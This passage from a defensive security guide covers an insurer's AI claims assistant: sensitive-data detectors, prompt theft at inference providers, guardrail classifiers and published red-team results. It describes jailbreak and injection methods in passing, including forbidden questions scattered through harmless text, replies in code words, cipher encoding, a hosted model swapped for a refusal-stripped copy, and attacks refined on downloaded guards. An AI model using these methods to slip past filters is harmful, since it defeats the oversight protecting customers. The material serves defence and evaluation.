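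When an employee pastes data into a prompt, the laptop is the earliest place to check it. Some organisations rely on written rules instead. Hong Kong's government, for example, tells its staff not to enter classified or personal data into outside AI platforms, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Written rules cost little, but without a check nobody finds out when someone breaks them.

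A gateway covers many programs at once, which also makes it attractive to attackers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways and collected credentials. An intruder in the insurer's gateway could read every prompt that passed through it.

### How detectors recognise sensitive data

The simplest detectors look for a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row, and then test a checksum. Card numbers use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If the card number is valid, the total is a multiple of ten. A random number passes one time in ten, so the checksum removes about 90% of false matches. If the insurer's claim references were random 16-digit numbers, the detector would still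 flag a tenth of them as card numbers.

Exact matching looks for the insurer's own records instead of a general format. The insurer computes a hash of every customer's account number and gives the detector the list of hashes. The detector removes spaces and punctuation from each number in a message, hashes it and looks for a match. False alarms are rare, but the method can't recognise an account that isn't on the list, or a description of someone's injuries. Hashing alone protects short numbers poorly. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief with the list could hash them all and recover the customers' account numbers. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation prevents this as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

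Names have no fixed format, so developers train named-entity models to recognise them from the surrounding words. Microsoft's open-source Presidio combines such a model with pattern matching, but small differences in typing can affect what it detects. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated examples in which Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

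A language model can also detect sensitive data. Its developer describes what counts as sensitive, and the model marks the relevant words. It can use context that the other methods ignore, for example to tell whether "May" is a customer or a month. It is slower and costs more per message, and if an outside company runs the model, the insurer has to send that company the data it wants to protect.

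### What recent tests found

Zhou and colleagues studied 1,000 maths tutoring sessions from which the tutoring company had already removed personal data using Presidio. The system had redacted text in 4,648 messages, and in 65% of these at least one redaction covered something that wasn't personal data. For example, it apparently mistook the decimals in the answer to 9351 ÷ 7 for a driving licence number. It also missed personal data in 201 messages, mostly names. These figures imply a per-message precision of about 35% and a recall of very roughly 89%.

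The researchers compared detectors by F1 score. Presidio scored 0.379. A language model scored 0.802 when its instructions warned it about mathematical content, and 0.821 when they also took account of which parts of the conversation were dense with maths. The original messages were no longer available, so a language model had judged the old redactions and filled the gaps with invented text. People checked samples of its work, but using a language model for this may have favoured the language-model detectors. As the researchers expected, the false redactions were concentrated in maths-heavy passages, which made up 37% of the text but contained 56% of the false redactions and only 22% of the correct ones.

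Claims messages are also full of numbers, such as repair costs, mileages and part codes. A detector that removes them could leave the model unable to assess the claim.

Even correct redactions can make an answer worse. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor with back pain who asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. The answer depends on the supervisor's job and back pain, but not on their home town or number of children. The researchers fine-tuned small models to find personal details and decide which ones are needed to answer each question. An organisation can run these models itself, so the unmasked text stays on its own computers.

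They tested the detectors on 200 computer-generated questions and 150 real ones from Reddit:

| Detector | Recall, generated | Precision, generated | Recall, Reddit | Precision, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 44% | 70% | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 70% | 41% | 57% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96% | 97% | 81% | 86% |

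The Reddit results are the better guide because the fine-tuned model was trained on questions generated the same way as those in the first test. On the Reddit data, it missed 19% of personal details, about twice as many as GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison puts Presidio at a disadvantage because it looks for a fixed set of data types, and the test also included details such as a person's occupation. All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

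Deciding what to keep introduces more errors. Of the unnecessary details that the fine-tuned model found on Reddit, it wrongly marked about 32% as necessary. If it found necessary and unnecessary details equally often, it would have masked only about 55% of the unnecessary ones. In the CAPID data, questions almost never depended on a name or an identifying code, but 56% of health details mattered to the question. The insurer could therefore prevent some of these errors by always masking names and policy numbers and letting the model decide only about the rest.

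### What to do when a detector finds something

Blocking stops the whole message. It suits passwords, which the model never needs, but it will rightly annoy a customer who can't report an accident because she included her medical history. Masking replaces the sensitive words with a label such as [ACCOUNT NUMBER] and lets the rest through.

A reversible placeholder is more useful when the answer has to contain the real value. The insurer's software replaces a customer's name with [CUSTOMER_1] and stores the pair in a table that never leaves the insurer's servers. When the outside model returns a letter addressed to [CUSTOMER_1], the software puts the name back. Before doing so, it should check that the letter is going to that customer, because restoring the name in a misdirected letter would reveal it to someone else. As with rewritten training data, the details that remain may still identify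 someone.

For employees, a warning can work better than a block. The employee sees what the laptop detected and chooses whether to send it. This lets legitimate work continue, but people who see too many false warnings will start clicking through them. Logging records the event without interrupting anyone, so it is a sensible way to try out a new detector before using it to warn or block. The log should contain the type of data and a masked excerpt rather than the full text, which would create another collection of secrets to protect.

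Answers need an extra precaution because many chat services display them while the model is still writing, so a customer might see half an account number before the detector recognises it. The insurer can hold back each sentence until the detector has checked it, which causes a short delay.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 0.5% of the assistant's 50,000 daily messages contain regulated data, such as medical records, that the insurer may not send to the rented model. That is 250 messages. A detector with 95% recall catches about 238 of them. If it also has a false positive rate of 2%, it flags 995 of the 49,750 harmless messages. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of messages containing regulated data, its precision is

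$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.005}{0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 0.995} \approx 0.19$$

Four out of five alerts are therefore false, even though the detector seems accurate. If an employee spends two minutes on each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes 41 hours. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the detector could flag only about one in 1,900 harmless messages.

A second check can help a great deal, depending on how the insurer uses it. Suppose a language-model judge has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 5%:

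| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 238 | 995 | 12 | 19% |
| Both must agree, with unrelated errors | 214 | 50 | 36 | 81% |
| Both must agree, but the judge accepts 30% of the first detector's false alerts | 214 | 299 | 36 | 42% |
| Either one is enough | 249 | 3,433 | 1 | 7% |

The 81% figure assumes that the two detectors make unrelated errors, which is optimistic. If one detector misclassifies a repair invoice as a medical bill, the other may well do the same. The insurer should therefore test the judge on messages that the first detector has flagged.

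Requiring both detectors to agree also triples the number of missed messages. The insurer can avoid most of these extra misses by having the software mask the suspicious words automatically when only the first detector flags a message, and hold the message for an employee when both do. Masking a harmless number occasionally spoils an answer, but no employee has to review it.

### Dragos's test with two million prompts

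The insurer's own checks can't show what happens to a prompt after another company receives it. Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated this between July and November 2026 using canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Moore (2026) reported the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and credentials, including working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so if a person or program used it, the researchers knew which prompt had been read and which model, router and privacy setting were involved.

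They also traced the routes that requests took. Some prompts included a link to an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Deliberately faulty requests produced error messages that exposed the companies further along the route. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred passed through a system that the researchers couldn't identify.

Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that the attacker tried some keys within hours, searched for stored files and more secrets, and attempted to create new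 users to keep their access. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts or replies after answering. An intruder can still steal data from a provider that keeps this promise, by copying prompts as they arrive. That seems to have happened in the largest breach, where the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran.

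Other leaks didn't require a break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets each request, sellers offered low prices, turned on logging and read what came through. A person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Some of the requests came from a router whose operator was forwarding them to the marketplace without telling its customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

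A Chinese AI lab's systems also opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection", and they opened links even when customers reached the models through American hosting companies. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

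More than three providers may have been breached, because a thief who copied prompts but never tried the fake secrets would have gone unnoticed. The opened links are harder to interpret than the use of stolen keys, because security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous, while nobody has an innocent reason to log in with someone else's AWS key.

### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

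On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each a provider's access point for a particular model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the researchers had flagged some of these providers and that OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

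Dragos's report didn't name the Chinese lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos later identified it as MiniMax. On 24 November MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It says it has deleted the links, turned off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and found no sign of other prompt content reaching outsiders.

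This explanation plausibly accounts for the automatic visits and may also account for the chat message. Dragos had given the provider the first eight characters of the link, so an employee could have found the complete link by searching a log of links for them. The Hacker News instead takes the message as proof that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt. The explanation fits less well with the finding that a program on a different cloud service later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. Even if MiniMax's account is correct, the company stored part of what customers had asked it not to keep.

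In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) summarises incidents that three other providers disclosed. At Together AI, a coding agent published an access token by mistake, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. At Phala, an attacker took over a server and for more than two weeks could read requests as they were processed. At Novita, a routing error sent more requests to MiniMax than customers had agreed to. Not storing prompts would have prevented the theft at Together AI, but it wouldn't have stopped the attacker at Phala or kept Novita's requests away from MiniMax.

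### When a company on the route changes the answer

A company that can read an answer can usually also alter it. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's answer may request an action. A dishonest router could change the account number in a claim update, or the command in a coding agent's reply, and the insurer's software would receive what looked like an ordinary answer from the model it had requested. Dragos caught one seller adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to each prompt.

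An intruder can also replace the model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes an attacker who swapped a hosted model for a copy modified to stop refusing requests. The copy answered customers for just over two days. It did as well as the original on tests of ability, but on one set of 100 harmful prompts it refused 1, while the original refused 98. The insurer could have detected this swap by sending a few such prompts every hour, but a test of how well the model assessed claims would have missed it.

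Regular testing won't catch a router that alters only one answer in a thousand. The controller's limits on what the assistant may do are a better defence. For example, the handler's phone call before any change of account would expose a false account number, whether it came from the model or a router.

### Keeping data away from other companies

The most dependable remedy is to leave secrets out of the prompt, because it works whatever the other companies do. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, recommends blocking secrets on the laptop. His employer, GitGuardian, sells software that does this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. The insurer never needs to send a password or an access key to a model, and it can replace most names and account numbers with placeholders. It can't replace the description of an injury if the model has to assess that injury.

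The insurer can limit how many companies see the data it has to send out. Dragos considers a direct contract with the company that runs the model the way to use an outside service with the least exposure. The contract can specify what that company may store and whom it may share data with, but it can't prevent a break-in. Large American providers also opened some of Dragos's links after the request had finished.

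If the insurer keeps using a router, it should choose the providers itself and require ZDR for every request. OpenRouter's default setting allows providers that may store data, and opting out of training doesn't exclude providers that store data without training on it. ZDR is still worth having because a company that really doesn't store prompts has no old ones for a thief to download.

The insurer can also plant its own canary tokens. It could put a different fake AWS key in a few invented claims for each provider, and treat any use of a key as a sign that someone has read its prompts. This costs very little and could have warned the three breached providers' customers within hours. But the alarm comes only after the theft, and only if the thief tries the key.

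If the insurer runs the larger model on its own computers, no outside company is involved. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, though a model large enough for the hardest claims may need a much more expensive one. Dragos thinks this makes sense for most teams only when the work is at its most sensitive. The insurer also has to secure the server, which many organisations do badly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a search that found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, only 2% of which required a login at the web level. The search counted only systems that outsiders could reach, so it doesn't show what share of private AI servers is exposed.

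### Confidential computing for prompts

Confidential computing can protect prompts as well as a model's weights on a rented server, as Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. The customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only a protected machine at the provider can read it, and a router in between sees only the encrypted text. Before sending anything, the software requests an attestation, a hardware-signed certificate that identifies the code running on that machine. It compares this with the published fingerprint of code that outsiders can inspect. If the public code doesn't store prompts, the customer has evidence of zero data retention rather than just a promise.

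Two providers that sell this service were broken into in autumn 2026. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI the protected hardware worked, but the provider had never set a password for an administrative function in SGLang, the software that ran the model inside it. That function could run new code, and a second flaw let an attacker reach it from outside. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode.

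An attestation shows which code is running but not whether that code is safe. Volunteer reviewers had noticed the missing password in August but overlooked the flaw that let outsiders in. Miller found only one professional audit of the software these services share.

The hardware has limits too. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that feeds old encrypted data back to a protected processor. The attacker must control the server and attach a device to its memory. This is hard to do remotely, but a dishonest data centre employee might manage it.

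Confidential computing still makes theft harder, because an intruder who takes over the rest of the provider's network gets only encrypted prompts. The insurer could use it for the few claims whose medical details it can't mask. It could also set its software to send a prompt only if the attestation matches a version of the code that its own engineers have reviewed.

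## Input and output guardrails

A repair estimate with hidden instructions for the assistant may contain no private data, in which case data loss prevention won't flag it. Guardrails check the input for the attack, or the model's output for signs that an attack has worked.

### One message from arrival to reply

When a customer uploads a ten-page repair estimate and asks when the insurer will pay, an ordinary program checks the file's size and counts the customer's messages that day before any model runs. Limits on both keep costs down and slow anyone trying different wordings to get past the later checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a test in which attackers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's filters and found one serious weakness. At 100 messages a day, one account would need more than five years to make that many attempts. But an attacker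 with 100 accounts would need only about 20 days, and a stranger writing to the claims mailbox can use a new address each time. The insurer could give mail from unknown senders its own daily limit, so that a large volume of it can't delay known customers.

Next, a classifier scores the question and the estimate for signs of injection or misuse. It should also score the passages the assistant retrieves from claim files, since outsiders wrote many of them. If the scores are low, the message goes to the main model.

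Another classifier scores the reply as the model writes it, and the software stops the reply if the score gets too high. The stop has to take effect at once. In a test of an earlier Anthropic filter, one participant seemed to have defeated it completely, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced this to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

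A classifier that checks a reply as it is generated has to judge it before it is complete, but this may have little effect on accuracy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), written by the developers of one such guard, reports an F1 score of 83.6 out of 100 across six English tests, level with the strongest guards that check only complete replies.

### Validating output before other software uses it

The model's output may also contain a request for the claims database. The controller expects the request in a fixed form, for example an action, a claim number and a new value. A validation program rejects requests with an action that isn't on its list, a claim number in the wrong format or an extra field. If the request is valid, the program passes the values to the database through a parameterised query, the usual protection against SQL injection.

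Before displaying a model's output on a web page, the program converts any characters that a browser would treat as code. It also removes links and images from unapproved sites, because a web address can carry private data to the site's owner. Models sometimes produce badly formed output even when there is no attack, so the program can ask for another attempt, up to a set number of times.

Validation takes little compute and is predictable, but it checks only the form of the output. A request to pay a thief passes if the account number has the right number of digits. Validation also doesn't check whether an answer about flood cover matches the policy, which is the purpose of grounding.

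### Rules, classifiers, policy-reading models and probes

The simplest guardrails are fixed rules, such as lists of banned phrases. They run almost instantly, and an engineer can see exactly why a rule blocked a message. However, attackers can get past the rules by rewording an attack, and the rules also block some harmless text. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how" but may trigger filters built for English.

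Some guardrails use small classifiers trained on examples. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download, has 22 million or 86 million parameters and scores text for signs of an attack. Meta's larger Llama Guard models sort prompts and replies into categories of harmful content. Small classifiers can mistake a harmless prompt for an attack because of its topic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that detectors trained specifically on prompt injections wrongly flagged 38–47% of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 15% and a small Llama Guard 3 model 18%, but both caught fewer than half of the injections.

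A larger model can apply a written policy. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy along with the text to check, so the insurer's staff could change the rules in an afternoon without retraining the model. However, small changes in the instructions can greatly change the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares four wordings of the instructions for a judge model. Recall for indirect injection ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording with 93% recall, which told the model to act as a security analyst, led it to flag 91% of the harmless emails in one test set, which would make it useless for the claims mailbox.

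Policy-reading models are also slower, especially if they write out their reasoning first. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a guard that does so took 792 milliseconds per check. The paper's own guard, which is the same size but doesn't write out its reasoning, took 57 milliseconds and was slightly more accurate.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal state, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment on role tags. The model has already computed this state to write its reply, so the probe adds only one short calculation:

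$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the conversation at the current token, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model. The insurer could add a probe to its open-weight model, but not to a rented model whose internal state it can't see.

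Probes still mainly detect the kinds of input they were trained to detect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe and Llama Guard had similar false positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard). The probe's recall on indirect injection was 26 percentage points higher, but it caught only 65% of openly harmful requests in conversation, while Llama Guard caught 97%.

Separate checks are useful even when the main model is good at spotting attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, then followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

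### Products on the market

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, updated in November 2026, lists 17 products, with each entry checked against the maker's website or another public source. Five have open-source editions. These include Meta's tools, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which lets developers program their own checks, and Guardrails AI, which offers ready-made validators for inputs and outputs.

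Several commercial services cover more than the customer's message. Azure's Prompt Shields checks for attacks in both users' prompts and documents. Check Point's AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, also screens an agent's tool calls and the tools' responses. Fortinet's FortiAIGate adds rate limits and a budget for each team. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails combines word filters, banned topics and detection of personal data.

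The insurer should check that someone still maintains a product, because new attacks keep appearing. LLM Guard's developers archived it in July 2026, and nobody has updated the code of Vigil, another open-source scanner, since January 2024.

### Training a classifier

Sharma and colleagues start with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and block. One example allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example prompts and replies for every category. Software translates these, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless questions from contractors, then fine-tune a language model to distinguish content it should allow from content it should block.

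The insurer could write its own constitution, which would forbid document text that addresses the assistant or asks for files to be sent to a new address. It should list harmless content just as carefully, including messages in which customers write "ignore my last email", swear about a delay or describe a serious injury. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to block them.

A classifier can also learn a difference that has nothing to do with attacks. If all the attacks in its training data come from web forums and all the harmless text comes from letters, it may learn to recognise forums. Chen and colleagues avoid this by training on 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in a pair are identical except that one contains an injection, usually one found on a live website. In training, the detector has to classify both pages correctly and score the page with the injection higher than the clean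 one by a set margin.

The text detector has only 0.8 billion parameters, but it had higher F1 scores than every large model tested. It wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the page format, while GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14–15%. The test favours the small detector because its training pages come from the same collection as the test pages.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the insurer has to choose the score at which the software acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. Two large models in Chen and colleagues' test showed opposite sides of this tradeoff. GPT-6 Astra raised many false flags, but the figures imply that it missed only 3–4% of the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 missed about a fifth of the attacks while flagging just 4–5% of harmless pages.

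*Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets a threshold by scoring a set of harmless messages and choosing the value that 99% of them fall below. The insurer could do this with 10,000 recent messages that staff have checked, 100 of which would score above the threshold. If later messages resemble these, the classifier will wrongly flag about 1% of them, or 500 a day. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also evaluates detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. Attacks are rare, so most flags will be false even at that rate, as with DLP alerts.

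Long documents make this worse. The detectors in *Confidently Wrong* read only the first 512 tokens of each input. If the insurer did the same, an attacker could put the instructions on page nine, so its software has to split the ten-page estimate into perhaps ten pieces and score each one. With a 1% chance of a false flag on each piece, and errors that are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless estimate is

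$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

F1 scores, which many developers use to compare guards, can hide such problems. *Exstill* (2026) compares a guard made by its own researchers with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Their F1 scores were within one point, but the new guard flagged 9.8% of the harmless items in one comparison, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

The harm from a false flag depends on how the software responds to it. Sendín points out that people may swear from stress when they report an accident, and that blocking them makes a bad experience worse. Instead of refusing, the software can leave the estimate out of the prompt and answer from the rest of the claim file, or pass the conversation to a claims handler.

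### Checking suspicious messages twice

Running the most accurate guard on every message may be too slow or expensive. The insurer can screen all 50,000 daily messages with a faster, cheaper check and run the accurate guard only on those it flags. If the first check flags 5%, the accurate guard reads 2,500 messages a day. That share is realistic even on a day with no attacks, since *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guard intercepted 3.7–5.1% of real harmless queries.

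If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per message, the costly one $c_2$, and a share $e$ goes on to the second check, the average cost per message is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per message and the costly one costs 20. Running the costly check on every message would cost 20 units per message, while the two-step design would cost $1 + 0.05 \times 20 = 2$. The same formula gives the average delay. With the two check times in *RealGuard*, the average would be about 97 milliseconds instead of 792, although each of the 2,500 flagged messages would take about 850.

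Suppose that 50 of the day's 50,000 messages are attacks, and the first check flags 48 of them along with 2,452 harmless messages. If the second check catches 95% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages, it finds 46 attacks and raises 49 false alarms. Run on all 50,000 messages, it would have caught one or two more attacks but raised about 1,000 false alarms. The 2% figure is optimistic, since the harmless messages that reach the second check are the ones that look most like attacks. At 10%, it would raise 245 false alarms.

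The two attacks that the first check misses never reach the second check, so the first threshold should be low. The insurer can set it low because the first check doesn't refuse anyone.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field.

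For the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively tried, for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a single strategy that answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success is weak evidence about how a usable filter would perform.

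An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, was usable. On a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a statistically insignificant rise, and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, describes a week-long public challenge in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

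Later testing showed that attackers could get past this design by scattering a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, or by having the model use code words in its reply, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. A classifier that checked only the reply did not flag it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers.

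To reduce compute, the researchers first put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of the main one, and escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the first step then accounts for about 77% of the compute, so reducing its share was the obvious next improvement. In the final system, a probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to a second classifier. The final score for escalated exchanges gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. The two tend to make different mistakes.

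| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as the main model. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of weaknesses are so small. If the final system were only as strong as the two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 weaknesses on average, and testers would find one or none almost half the time. If it were as weak as the older pair, they would still find one or none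 about 12% of the time.

Anthropic also says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older pair in the table refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop seems to come from retuning the older design. At 0.05%, the final system would refuse 25 of the insurer's 50,000 daily messages.

Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The insurer can copy the method, but these results concern questions about weapons, and a classifier trained for those wouldn't flag an instruction to change a payout account.

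### Four commercial guardrails tested in Dutch

Sendín, an engineer at the consultancy ML6, tested four commercial services on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. All four ran on default or nearly default settings. The last column shows how many harmless messages each service would flag per day at the insurer if nearly all of its 50,000 messages were harmless.

| Service | Recall | False positive rate | Time for all prompts | False flags per day at the insurer |
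|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 2 hours | 3,450 |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 30 minutes | 5,450 |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 10 minutes | 4,450 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 1 hour | 7,750 |

Cisco and Google caught almost the same share of attacks, so Cisco's lower false positive rate is an advantage on this data. AWS's low recall may partly reflect a cautious default threshold. Sendín sells none of these products, but his biography lists past work with Cisco, whose service performed best. Some of the prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary claims messages should cause fewer false flags. Even at a fifth of these rates, each service would flag hundreds of harmless messages a day, too many to refuse outright.

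The times depended on rate limits and settings, and they don't show how long a single customer would wait. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents an open guard model and reports a median delay of 14 milliseconds for it, compared with 153 for Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version. The new model took 33 milliseconds under different server settings, so the insurer should measure delay on its own servers.

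The best guard may depend on the kind of text it checks. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open guards on harmful and harmless prompts and on models' replies. Google's ShieldGemma models blocked a lot of harmless content, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by missing harmful content. But *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that a ShieldGemma model wrongly blocked only 1.3% of harmless medical questions, while a Llama Guard model blocked 6.4%. Both caught more than 98% of the harmful questions. Claims messages contain plenty of medical detail, so the insurer should test candidate guards on its own past messages.

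### Guardrails in other languages

Sendín didn't test the same prompts in English, so his results don't show how much of the error is due to Dutch. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) isolated the effect of language by translating only the user's request. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. The action, the documents and the correct answer stayed the same, so any change in a guard's decisions came from the language.

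Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Medium-sized open guards tended to block more harmless actions, and the false positive rate of one with 30 billion parameters rose by 4.7 percentage points in German. Some of the small guards missed more attacks, and the recall of one with 9 billion parameters fell by 3.1 points in German and 7.4 in Amharic. Some individual cases were far more extreme than the averages. Translating a single instruction into Turkish raised the share of its steps blocked by one guard from 12% to 92%.

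In Wu and colleagues' test, however, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones, perhaps because the Chinese prompts were easier. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian did well on a benchmark that includes French, German, Italian and Spanish, although IBM used only English data to train it as a guard.

Guardrails have more trouble with disguised text than with translated text. In Wu and colleagues' test, the two best guards' F1 scores on models' final replies fell from about 85 to 35 or below when attackers encoded their requests with simple ciphers.

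### What a filter is worth when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a published defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection can get past it.

Defenders reply that a beatable filter still makes attackers work harder and gives warning of them. Anthropic's tests support the first claim. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak against the older pair of classifiers, and 100 hours to find the only one against the exchange classifier. Anthropic said in a 2025 post that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and then update the classifiers, which it didn't do during the public challenge. If a customer's account triggers the insurer's injection check 20 times in one evening, a handler should review the account even if the next message passes.

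This reply is weaker against an attacker who practises elsewhere, since anyone can download Llama Guard or Prompt Guard, refine an attack on a private copy and send the insurer only the version that passes. The insurer can make this harder by training its own classifier and keeping it private. The insurer also needs alerts from the controls behind the model, because an attempt to send a claim file to an unapproved address should raise an alarm even if the email that caused it passed every filter.

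## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

An assistant can wrongly tell a customer that her policy covers flood damage, even when its reply passes every guardrail. Grounding makes such errors easier to prevent and catch because the assistant must answer from the policy text and show which passage it used. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program chooses those passages, so the quality of the search limits the quality of the answer.

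### How the search finds a passage

Before any customer asks a question, a program splits the policy documents and claim files into passages of perhaps 300 words. A bad split can change the meaning. If the cover for burst pipes is in one passage and the exclusion for homes that have stood empty for 60 days is in the next, the search may return only the first. Splitting at headings and letting neighbouring passages overlap make this less likely. The program also labels each passage with its source, date, policy version and claim number.

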